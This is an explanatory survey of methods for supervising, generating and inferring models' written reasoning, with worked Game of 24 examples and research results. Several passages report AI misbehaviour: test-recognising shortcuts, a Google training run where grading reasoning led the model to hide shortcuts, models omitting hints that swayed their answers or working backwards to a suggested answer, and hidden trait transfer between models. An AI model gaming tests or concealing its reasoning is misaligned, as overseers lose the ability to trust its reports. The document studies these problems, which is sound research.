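Suppose the problem is to minimize (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a > b and ab = 8, and a solution starts with (a − b − 4)² ≥ 0. By expanding the square and substituting ab = 8, a labeler can confirm in a minute that a² + b² is at least 8(a − b). The fraction is therefore at least 8, and it equals 8 when a − b = 4. The step is correct and easy to verify, and it nearly finishes the problem, so it qualifies as positive under Lightman and colleagues' instructions. But someone who doesn't yet know that the answer is 8 has no reason to write down that square, though a program that searched through thousands of identities might well start with it.

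A labeler could call a step unreasonable because nothing before it explains why someone would think of it, but the usual criteria don't prompt that objection. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of judges on very hard mathematics, counts a step as correct if its content is right and consistent with the problem and everything before it. Lightman and colleagues also withheld reference solutions from their labelers to avoid biasing them towards one path. This makes sense if any valid path will do, but a developer who wants an AI to imitate people cares a great deal about which path people take.

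The labels also penalize steps that people do take. The solver in the Game of 24 forgets the 7 and subtracts 8 from 32. Under the rule used by Uesato and colleagues, this is a major mistake because she can't reach a solution without undoing it. Every later step then counts as incorrect, even when she notices the 7 and finds a solution that works. For most of PRM800K, labelers stopped at the first negative step, so her recovery would have received no label.

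*VersaPRM* (2025) has a more forgiving rubric, in which a good step may correct an earlier mistake or explore a sensible approach that fails. But the judge must mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. An expert's hunch that a certain method will solve a problem is typical of human reasoning, and often nobody can verify it quickly.

Such labels may be good enough for Ought, but they work against the familiar mistakes that Conjecture wanted to keep.

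Process supervision can still leave a model's reasoning looking fairly human, because the model learned from human text before anyone judged its steps. Let p(s) be the probability that it writes step s next, and a(s) the probability that a labeler accepts it. If the developer samples steps at random and discards those that labelers reject, the share of step s among the rest is

p(s) × a(s) / (sum of p × a over all possible steps)

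Suppose the model starts with 8 × 4 in 60% of attempts and with 8/8 in 10%, and labelers accept both equally often. After filtering, 8 × 4 is still six times as common as 8/8. The labels have preserved a human preference that the model had already learned in its earlier training.

Stronger selection can remove even the more common first move. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and then trained the model on the resulting solutions. In the table above, 8/8 scores 0.98 and 8 × 4 scores 0.97. At least one of the 96 candidates will almost certainly be 8/8, so 8 × 4 would almost never be kept, even though people play it more often and the 0.01 difference does not reflect how people play.

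Early in the PRM800K project, labelers could write their own next step when every candidate was bad. This produced a small record of what people would do, but only where the model had failed. Lightman and colleagues dropped the option because solutions continued this way often got stuck, either in reasonable remarks that led nowhere or in errors that needed constant correction. About 5% of the labels came from this early phase.

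A developer interested in process imitation could revive the idea by having labelers write their own next step before they see the model's. This would take more work than a click but less than writing a full solution, and it would show how often the steps people write differ from the ones they would accept. Asking labelers "would you have thought of this?" would be easier, but people who have just read a good idea may overestimate how likely they were to think of it themselves.

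### Rewarding the writing

A reward for written steps acts on what the model writes, which may differ from what it does. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts can therefore give the highest reward to a model that hides them. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results without doing the calculation. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning the shortcut in the written reasoning loses 0.5. A model that tries honestly and fails gets 0, one that takes the shortcut and mentions it gets 0.5, and one that takes it without mentioning it gets 1.

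Google measured this effect in a training run whose grader could see the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

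Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the grader. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This is good evidence, though from only two runs, that grading the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning during reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a less alarming result. Its analysis found no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The damage probably depends on what the grader penalises and how strongly. OpenAI and Google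 both try to avoid this kind of training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

A developer who rewards human-looking steps would create the same incentive. The model could learn to write "oh, the seven" at a plausible moment while finding its answer in some other way, and labelers who see only the text would approve. Choosing among finished solutions is safer because the model never learns from the choice. Even so, picking the best of 1,860 will still favour any solution that fools the judge. People's judgements of whether steps look human would probably be more useful as a test that the developer keeps out of training.

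## Generating the missing reasoning with models

A developer who has questions and answers but no record of the reasoning can have a model write it. Generated traces cost little to produce, and in the experiments with mathematics problems they usually raised accuracy more than human solutions did. How much they reveal about human thinking depends on what human data the developer uses to choose among them, and the most common methods use very little.

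### Copying a stronger model

Distillation needs a set of questions, a capable model as the teacher and a weaker model as the student. The teacher writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The developer usually discards traces that end in a wrong answer or break the required format, then fine-tunes the student on the rest. DeepSeek used this method to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

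In a common variant, the teacher also sees the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 2,674 questions with their answers and asked for reasoning steps that began with "Okay". The model produced 1,915 usable traces on the first attempt and another 493 on the second. A trace counted as usable if it existed and had the right format, even if its steps didn't lead to the answer.

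People influence such traces only through the text that the teacher learned from and, in the variant, through any answers they wrote.

### Training on attempts that succeed

A model can also learn from its own traces. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model attempts every question, the developer keeps the traces that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them before trying again. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that when an attempt fails, STaR gives the model the answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. This lets the model learn from questions it can't yet solve, but the model writes those traces by working backwards from a known answer. In 2024, Quiet-STaR extended the idea to ordinary text. The model writes short thoughts as it reads, and training rewards the thoughts that help it predict the next words.

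Reinforcement learning on checked answers also uses failures. In a widely used version, the model writes a group of attempts at each question, a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get a score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

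The answer key is the only human data used to select among the attempts, so this training may remove human habits learned in earlier training whenever they lower the score. For example, it would tend to remove people's habit of neglecting division in the Game of 24.

### Whether a model's own traces teach it better

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report that a model learned more from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They used 1,000 problems to train a reasoning model to write less. After training on its own traces, it scored the equivalent of 15 out of 30 on one mathematics competition and 16 out of 30 on another. After training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it scored 13 and 8. Fan and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's notation and level of detail force the model being trained to change its style and improve at the same time.

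The evidence is weak. Training on a different set of external traces gave scores of 14 and 15, only one problem lower in each competition. Before any of this training, the model scored 22 and 12, so both sets of traces made it worse at the first competition. In Fan and colleagues' main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same trained model scores only 32.7% on the second competition, compared with 53.3% in the smaller comparison.

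Other results are mixed. In *π²* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B improved from 37.95 to 42.35 on tests of reading long documents after training on its own traces, about the same as with traces from larger models (42.23). But this was with the model set to reason briefly, and its own traces brought no improvement when it reasoned at length. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method, Trace Inversion, whose reconstructed traces sometimes improved a student model more than the originals did, but did worse on coding. A model's own traces can probably match a stronger model's when the student already has the ability and only needs to use it. However, they have even less connection to human thinking than a good teacher model's traces do.

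### Reasoning as a hidden variable

A developer who wants traces tied to people can start from something a person wrote or decided and infer the reasoning that might have led to it. The developer has x and y and treats z as a hidden variable, one that affects the data but that nobody observed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trace given the question and the recorded answer is

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

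A trace therefore does well if the model might have written it without knowing the answer, and if it makes the answer likely. Expectation-maximisation is a standard way of fitting a model with hidden variables. It alternates between estimating those variables and refitting the model:

1. Show the model x and y and have it propose several traces. Call the probability of proposing a given trace q(z | x, y).
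2. Give each proposed trace the weight p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y).
3. Pick one trace at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
4. Retrain the model to write the chosen trace and then y, as if a person had supplied both.
5. Repeat with the retrained model.

In the earlier Game of 24 example with 4, 7, 8 and 8, the recorded answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4. The table sorts everything the model might write into four kinds of trace. The probabilities are made up.

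| Trace | p(z given x) | p(y given x, z) | Product | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 8/8 and calculate straight through | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Try 8 × 4 − 8, notice the unused 7, then aim for 6 × 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Aim for 6 × 4 immediately | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.20, which is the model's initial probability of giving the recorded answer. Dividing each product by 0.20 gives the last column. If the retrained model writes traces in those proportions and nothing else changes, its probability of giving the answer rises to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.65. A second round raises it to about 0.79.

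The solver actually made the detour through 8 × 4 − 8. One round raises the probability of that trace from 0.05 to 0.20, but the tidy calculation in the first row stays twice as likely, however many rounds follow. Both traces make the answer equally likely, so the loop preserves the ratio between their probabilities that the model began with.

Dividing by q corrects for models' tendency to write tidy solutions once they have seen the answer. Suppose the model proposes the tidy calculation 60% of the time and the detour 10%. Their weights are 0.08/0.60 = 0.13 and 0.04/0.10 = 0.40. If each appears once among the proposals, the detour is three times as likely to be picked. The weights do not correct for any bias in what the model writes without seeing the answer.

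### Inferring the thoughts behind ordinary text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, applied this approach to web pages about mathematics. They split each page into passages averaging about eight sentences. The earlier text was x, the next passage was y, and z was the thought that might connect them.

Ruan and colleagues first tried this without the loop. They had GPT-4o-mini write a thought for every passage in 480 million tokens of text, supplying missing background knowledge and reasoning steps. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the result and compared this with other uses of the same training budget.

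| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so help from a stronger model can't explain the whole gain.

Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts on 240 million tokens only to start TinyLlama on the loop. TinyLlama then proposed four thoughts for each passage in another 1.92 billion tokens, picked one by weight and trained on the result. Its MATH score rose over three rounds and beat the scores of models trained on the raw pages for as long. Proposing more thoughts per passage, up to eight, also helped. However, TinyLlama's GSM8K score fell over the rounds when it answered from a few worked examples, possibly because training on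 so much mathematical text had weakened its understanding of everyday language.

None of this work used recorded human reasoning. Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a proxy for real ones, but some look more like notes for a reader. In one example, a web page's author tells readers to shift their data so that its average is zero, and the inferred thought explains why the method requires this. The author may have known the reason for years and not thought about it while writing. A thought can make a passage easier to predict by giving the model information that readers need, even if the writer never had that thought.

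In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tried to imitate expert thinking more closely. They had Google's Gemma2-9B-it write thoughts, including hesitations, recalled facts, decisions and checks, for 150,000 passages of scientific and mathematical text and 150,000 from American court opinions. They then trained the base version of the same model on each set.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the base model scored 65.8%. Training on the plain scientific passages raised this to 67.3%, and adding the thoughts raised it to 69.1%. Training on the court opinions gave 66.7% without the thoughts and 68.1% with them. The advantage of adding thoughts grew to about 8 points on the hardest questions. Thoughts about legal text even raised accuracy in science from 64.0% to 68.3%, compared with 66.2% for the plain opinions.

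Ishibashi and colleagues did not check whether a thought made its passage more likely, and one of their printed examples shows what can go wrong. In the passage, a court explains that it will remove details of companies' bids from its decision because publishing them would put the companies at a competitive disadvantage. In the inferred thought, the writer searches for a reason and finds this one with an "Aha!". The model took the reason from the passage and invented the moment of discovery. The passage says that all the parties had agreed on what to remove, so the judge could well have taken the argument from their filings.

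### Inferring the thoughts behind ratings and choices

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with people's ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. A reasoning model read each item and the raters' instructions, then wrote 16 reasoning traces, each ending in a rating. For each item, the researchers kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on these traces.

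Kendall's tau measures agreement with people here. It is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Training with the traces raised the average tau over eight tasks from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the traces, because the smaller model normally reasons before it answers and training on the ratings alone stopped it from doing so. On one task, judging how engaging a story is, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

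Matching a rating is also a weak test of reasoning. A model that picked a number from 1 to 5 at random would have a 97% chance of matching a given rating at least once in 16 attempts. The filter dropped items for which no trace matched, so it tended to lose the cases in which people judged least like the model. For several datasets, the target was the median of several people's ratings, so there was no single rater whose thinking the trace could describe. Zhang and colleagues claimed only that the traces were useful and left open whether they resembled human thinking.

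In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used people's choices to score a model's predictions during reinforcement learning. In a typical problem, people choose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model reasons in writing, then predicts what share of people will choose each option. Its main reward is 1 minus the error, so if 71% choose the gamble and the model predicts 60%, the reward is 0.89.

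After training on 13,102 problems, the model predicted people's choices on new ones with a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Models trained to predict the choices without any reasoning did equally well. But the reasoning traces did depend on the training data. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's choices with those of a program that always took the option with the higher average payoff, the traces shifted towards calculating and comparing averages. With human choices, the traces also included motives such as risk aversion.

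These traces read like a psychologist's explanation of why people choose as they do, not like the thoughts of someone making the choice. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that the method can discover mechanisms missing from the model's training data. A model trained before psychologists developed prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, would probably not have produced it.

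*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) sets a more demanding target, which is to predict the exact words of a person's next reply in a conversation. The model writes a thought z before seeing the real reply y, and its reward is log p(y | x, z), the log probability it gives to that reply after the conversation x and the thought. The average of this reward over thoughts can never exceed log p(y | x), the log probability of the reply given the conversation alone. Raising the average therefore raises a lower bound on log p(y | x), which is the quantity the developer cares about.

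Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average log-probability of real replies from −3.56 to −1.72, and adding thoughts raised it to −1.24. When a language model graded the replies instead, the average fell to −10.2, because the model being trained learned to write long, accommodating replies that the grader scored highly. The human text was therefore essential. Simply letting a model think before it answers may not help. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found that switching on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models brought little or no consistent gain in predicting real users' behaviour, and that the reasoning traces often contained generic justifications.

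### Explaining experts that have no words

In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred reasoning from the actions of expert systems, mainly programs that compute near-optimal poker strategies. They warn that a model asked to explain an expert's action may rationalise, producing a plausible explanation with no causal link to the action.

Their remedy is to test every explanation. The student, Qwen3-8B, sees the state of the game and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. The description leaves out the exact probabilities so that the student can't copy them. For each explanation, Yang and colleagues calculate

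Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The method scores each explanation by Δ, which is how much it raises the student's own probability of choosing the expert's action. It keeps the best two explanations with a positive Δ, fine-tunes the student to write each one followed by the expert's strategy, and repeats for up to three rounds.

The selection of explanations matters, since choosing them at random gave worse play. In one small poker game, Yang and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent could win from each student. The figure was 0.16 for LeAct and 0.44 for a student trained on its own best attempts. In a much larger game, LeAct beat a student trained to copy the expert's actions without reasoning by 0.06 of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. On simulated cube-stacking tasks with no successful demonstration in the training data, LeAct got 58% of the cubes into place,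 compared with 40% for direct imitation.

Δ omits one part of the weight used in the expectation-maximisation loop, the ratio p(z | x) / q(z | x, y), which is hard to compute. This ratio gives more weight to explanations that the student might have written without seeing the expert's action. In the Game of 24 example, the tidy calculation and the detour both have a Δ of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, so LeAct would rank them equally. Yang and colleagues argue that omitting the ratio rarely changes the ranking, and their results suggest that the omission does little harm to play. It is a loss for process imitation, though, because the ratio is the part that lowers the weight of explanations that rely on hindsight.

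LeAct also shows that inferred traces can work without describing how the expert reached its decisions. A poker solver finds its strategy by repeated numerical calculation, so there is no verbal reasoning to recover. An explanation that passes the test affects how the student plays, but it had no part in the solver's choices. If the same method produced a student that played like a human champion, that would not show that the champion had thought the way the explanations describe.

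### How tightly human data constrain the traces

The table compares what people contribute under each method and how the developer decides which traces to use.

| Method | What people supply | What a trace must do |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The text that the teacher learned from | Usually, reach the right answer or fit the format |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Questions and an answer key | Reach the right answer |
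| Ishibashi and colleagues | Passages of text | Fit within a length limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ratings | End in the same rating |
| Zhu and colleagues | The share of people choosing each option | Lead to an accurate prediction |
| Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman | Replies in conversations | Make the exact words likely |
| Ruan and colleagues, in the loop | Passages of text | Make the exact words likely, and be something the model might write unprompted |

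LeAct is not in the table because its experts were not people. Its test could be applied to human actions, and would constrain a reasoning trace roughly in proportion to how hard the action is to predict.

A rating from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits of information, far too little to determine a reasoning trace of several hundred words. A passage carries much more, but much of it is about the subject rather than the writer's thinking. Many answers from one person, including mistakes, would constrain the traces better, but most of these datasets pool answers from many people.

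### Anchoring generated traces with human ones

Human traces could show how people reached an answer, which the answer alone leaves open. In the Game of 24 example, suppose that fine-tuning on think-aloud transcripts changed the model's initial probabilities to 0.02 for the tidy calculation, 0.10 for the detour and 0.08 for aiming at 6 × 4 immediately. The recorded answer would still have a probability of 0.20, but one round of the loop would now give the detour a share of 40% instead of 20%, and the tidy calculation 8% instead of 40%.

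A developer could do this by starting Ruan and colleagues' loop with human thoughts. Their first stage used about 550 million tokens of thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. Buying that many tokens from people would cost about $14 million at MIRI's lower rate. A more capable model might need only a few thousand traces, but nobody has established the number. The human traces would also have to cover the relevant kind of work.

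Human traces could also train a filter. *TraceForge* uses a critic, a model that learns to tell the real traces of one family of models from imitations. A critic trained on human transcripts could discard proposals that don't resemble them. But it might just check for hesitations and half-finished sentences, which are easy to fake, so its training examples would need to include generated traces with those features.

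*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) uses experts' finished solutions to generate reasoning traces. It reports that when a model is given the solution, its traces often refer to it and contain fewer self-corrections. The paper therefore has two copies of a model write each trace together. One is given only the problem and does most of the writing, while the other is also given the solution and takes over only when necessary. This should keep more of the search for a solution in the trace, but any false starts come from the model rather than the expert.

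The evidence that mixing works is mostly about accuracy, as is the evidence for human solutions that models edited or paraphrased. It doesn't show whether mixing preserves the steps people took. The recordings of the Game of 24 would suit a first trial of anchoring. A developer could train a model on a few hundred transcripts, have it infer traces for the remaining answers, and compare those traces with the real transcripts.

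## Risks of generated reasoning, and how to test for them

Generated traces are cheap to produce and often raise accuracy, but they can read well without making a model's behaviour easier to predict. The model may have reached its answer in a way the trace doesn't describe, or it may reason in a way no person would. It may also have picked up traits from its teacher model that don't show in the text. Reading more traces won't reveal most of these problems, so developers have to test for them.

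### Right answers after irrelevant steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it, and a correct path. A program can check every step of these records. For a second training set, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the record of a search through a different maze.

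| Search records in training | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Of these, with a valid trace | Correct paths, mazes that may have loops | Of these, with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled records wrote searches that didn't fit the maze they were given, yet they gave the right path more often than the models trained on matching records. Accuracy dipped when only some of the records were shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the training records need to be consistent but don't need to make sense. Writing extra tokens may help simply because it gives the network more computation before it answers, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

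The results for matching records are more encouraging for process imitation. The model without loops reproduced the algorithm's steps almost perfectly on the kind of maze it had trained on, even though the checker rejects any trace with even one illegal step. But in a separate experiment, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest.

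In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) review this and similar work, much of it from their own group at Arizona State University. They describe a model that was trained on complex mazes but failed on an empty grid, often after writing an extremely long trace. Anyone who could solve the mazes could easily solve an empty grid, so this is the kind of unfamiliar failure that Conjecture wanted to avoid.

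The evidence from language models is more mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models to answer questions by finding a fact in a passage. Some models were trained on traces that named the right fact and others on traces that named a wrong one, but all the training examples gave the correct final answer. The right traces produced the more accurate model in four of seven comparisons, and the wrong traces in the other three. In five of the seven, training on answers alone produced a more accurate model than training on right traces. These questions hardly needed written reasoning, so they are a poor test of whether its content matters.

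Content seems to matter more in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues' small model improved after training on math solutions that were mostly sensible but reached wrong answers, and got worse after training on nonsense.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to verify answers instead of judging them by the reasoning that precedes them. They cite an experiment in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Their advice is good when someone can verify the answer, but it doesn't help with a thirty-year forecast, the kind of task for which Ought wanted to check the steps.

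### Useful traces that people find hard to follow

Bhambri and colleagues also compared how useful traces were for training with how well people understood them. They trained models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, on summaries or explanations of those traces, and on short traces that a program had built to be correct. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model but one, and the short traces generally gave the lowest.

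One hundred people recruited through Prolific each saw one kind of trace. R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model had answered as it did, while the short traces scored 4.86. For mental effort, R1's traces scored 4.65 and the short ones 2.31.

The most useful training data may produce traces that are hard to read, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. But the ratings measured how clear a trace seemed, not whether it helped anyone predict what the model would do. Clear traces also aren't necessarily human. Transcripts of people thinking aloud might score badly too, because they contain half-finished sentences and changes of direction, so a developer who selected traces for clarity would probably discard some of the most human ones.

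### What models leave out

To test whether a model's trace includes what influenced its answer, researchers can add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint should appear in a faithful trace.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The exact figures are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

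Acknowledgements of hints appear far more often in models' private reasoning than in the answers users see. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, with rates from 19.6% to 94.7% depending on the model. The largest AI companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, so anyone who trains a student model on the visible answers will tend to collect explanations that leave out more than the full reasoning does.

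However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than models that don't reason at length. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. A multiple-choice question with a hint requires little reasoning, so traces may be least faithful on such questions. But the review also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

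People leave out influences too. Fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord that had given them the idea, which is not far from Claude's 25%. A model can therefore leave things out and still be humanlike, but for prediction it matters whether it leaves out the same things people do. People are known to overlook a small cue in the room, but a colleague who copied an answer from a note and then invented a page of working would be dishonest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model doing something similar. An analysis of its internal activity showed that, after someone suggested the answer was 4, the model worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4.

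A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning, as happened in the Google run whose grader could see that reasoning.

### Changing a step

If the written steps produce the answer, changing a step should sometimes change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had answered correctly and altered one step of its reasoning, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong conclusion. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

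| Test | Ignored the change | Openly corrected it | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable because the split between ignoring and correcting depended heavily on how the researchers instructed the model that classified the results. Problem difficulty explains most of the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate for school problems.

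Gemma evidently didn't need its written steps for the school problems, but it did rely on them for hard problems. This supports the reply that traces are more faithful when a model needs them. It also means that a supervisor learns least from the traces of easy, routine tasks, which may be most of what the supervisor sees. Which tasks are easy depends on the model. A stronger model could solve BIG-Bench Hard problems without written steps, and people might then learn less from its traces about how it works.

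A model that recovers from a false step may simply be careful. A person who found "3 × 4 = 15" in her notes might write 12 and carry on without comment. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often people do the same, and Jia and Mu did not test people. They also state that their method shows only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

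### Failed reasoning that still sounds coherent

Even a trace that the model relies on may not resemble human reasoning. The largest direct comparison is in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, first released in November 2025 and since revised. Its 236 participants each thought aloud while solving between 1 and 13 of 30 problems. Ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, such as what to do about a close friend who takes two days to answer messages, and ten were cases with no single right answer. The researchers compared the 1,346 human traces with 450 model traces, one per problem from each of 15 language models.

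GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then searched each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, including checking a step, setting a goal and assessing one's own knowledge. It scored each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Li, Kargupta and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, because longer traces contain more of these elements.

The models used every element that people used, and they used 25 of the 28 more often than people did. People more often considered their own circumstances and assessed their own abilities. In the example of the friend who was slow to reply, one participant explained that she was hurt because quick replies made her feel reassured, while a model discussed "the user" from outside and worked through possible diagnoses in order.

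People and models also differed in how they failed. Logical coherence scored 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. The gap for models was only about 0.18, so their incorrect traces were nearly as coherent as their correct ones. When people got the answer wrong, they spent more of the trace managing their own thinking (25%, against 17% in correct traces), and some said they were bad at this type of problem. Models checked their steps less in incorrect traces.

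This may be the most important difference for a supervisor. People learn to distrust a colleague who sounds unsure or whose explanation stops making sense. If a model's explanation still sounds coherent and confident when its reasoning fails, the supervisor can't rely on those signs, even if the model fails no more often than the colleague does.

The size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored the coherence of the traces and also judged whether their answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. It may have marked down some people's answers for rambling, which would exaggerate the link between incoherence and failure. The averages also imply that only about a fifth of the model traces failed, or around 90, compared with 836 human ones. And the human traces were transcribed speech, which is usually less orderly than writing. A fairer comparison would include people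 who typed their thoughts.

### Solving before understanding the problem

The order of the steps also differed. Li, Kargupta and colleagues identified which elements usually came first in a larger set of model traces. Models most often began by deriving consequences from the facts, doing so in 36% of traces for problems with a fixed procedure and 45% for diagnosis problems. Successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant facts and constraints, as people most often did on the diagnoses and cases.

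As problems became less clearly defined, people kept track of their goals and their own limits slightly more, while models did so less. Models also checked their work much less, but people checked theirs about as often as before. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, models check least on the problems where supervisors are also least able to catch a mistake.

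The models could reason in a different order when told to. The researchers turned the typical order of steps in successful traces into written instructions and added these instructions to the problem. The strongest third of the models improved by 9.7 percentage points on poorly defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. The weakest third lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem. Capable models can therefore follow a plan closer to the human one, though that doesn't make them carry out each step as a person would.

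None of this shows what training on human traces would achieve. The 15 models had learned their reasoning mostly from reinforcement learning or from other models, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. If a model were fine-tuned on think-aloud transcripts, its reasoning might well become more visibly disordered when it fails.

### Simulated students

Asking a model to sound like a learner doesn't seem to be enough. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark.

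When a student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote that it would go step by step, then explained nearly the whole solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving it more information about the problem, such as the tutor's feedback, made these differences larger.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the next steps right, but its average prediction was 69%, rising to 83% when it had more information. A smaller open model showed the same pattern. The study covered only ten students and one subject, and its prompts were deliberately simple. Borchers and colleagues think that a faithful simulation would probably need fine-tuning on real think-aloud data, so this workaround would probably still depend on the scarce data it was meant to replace.

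### Traits that pass unseen from teacher to student

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A filter discarded anything that was not a plain list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

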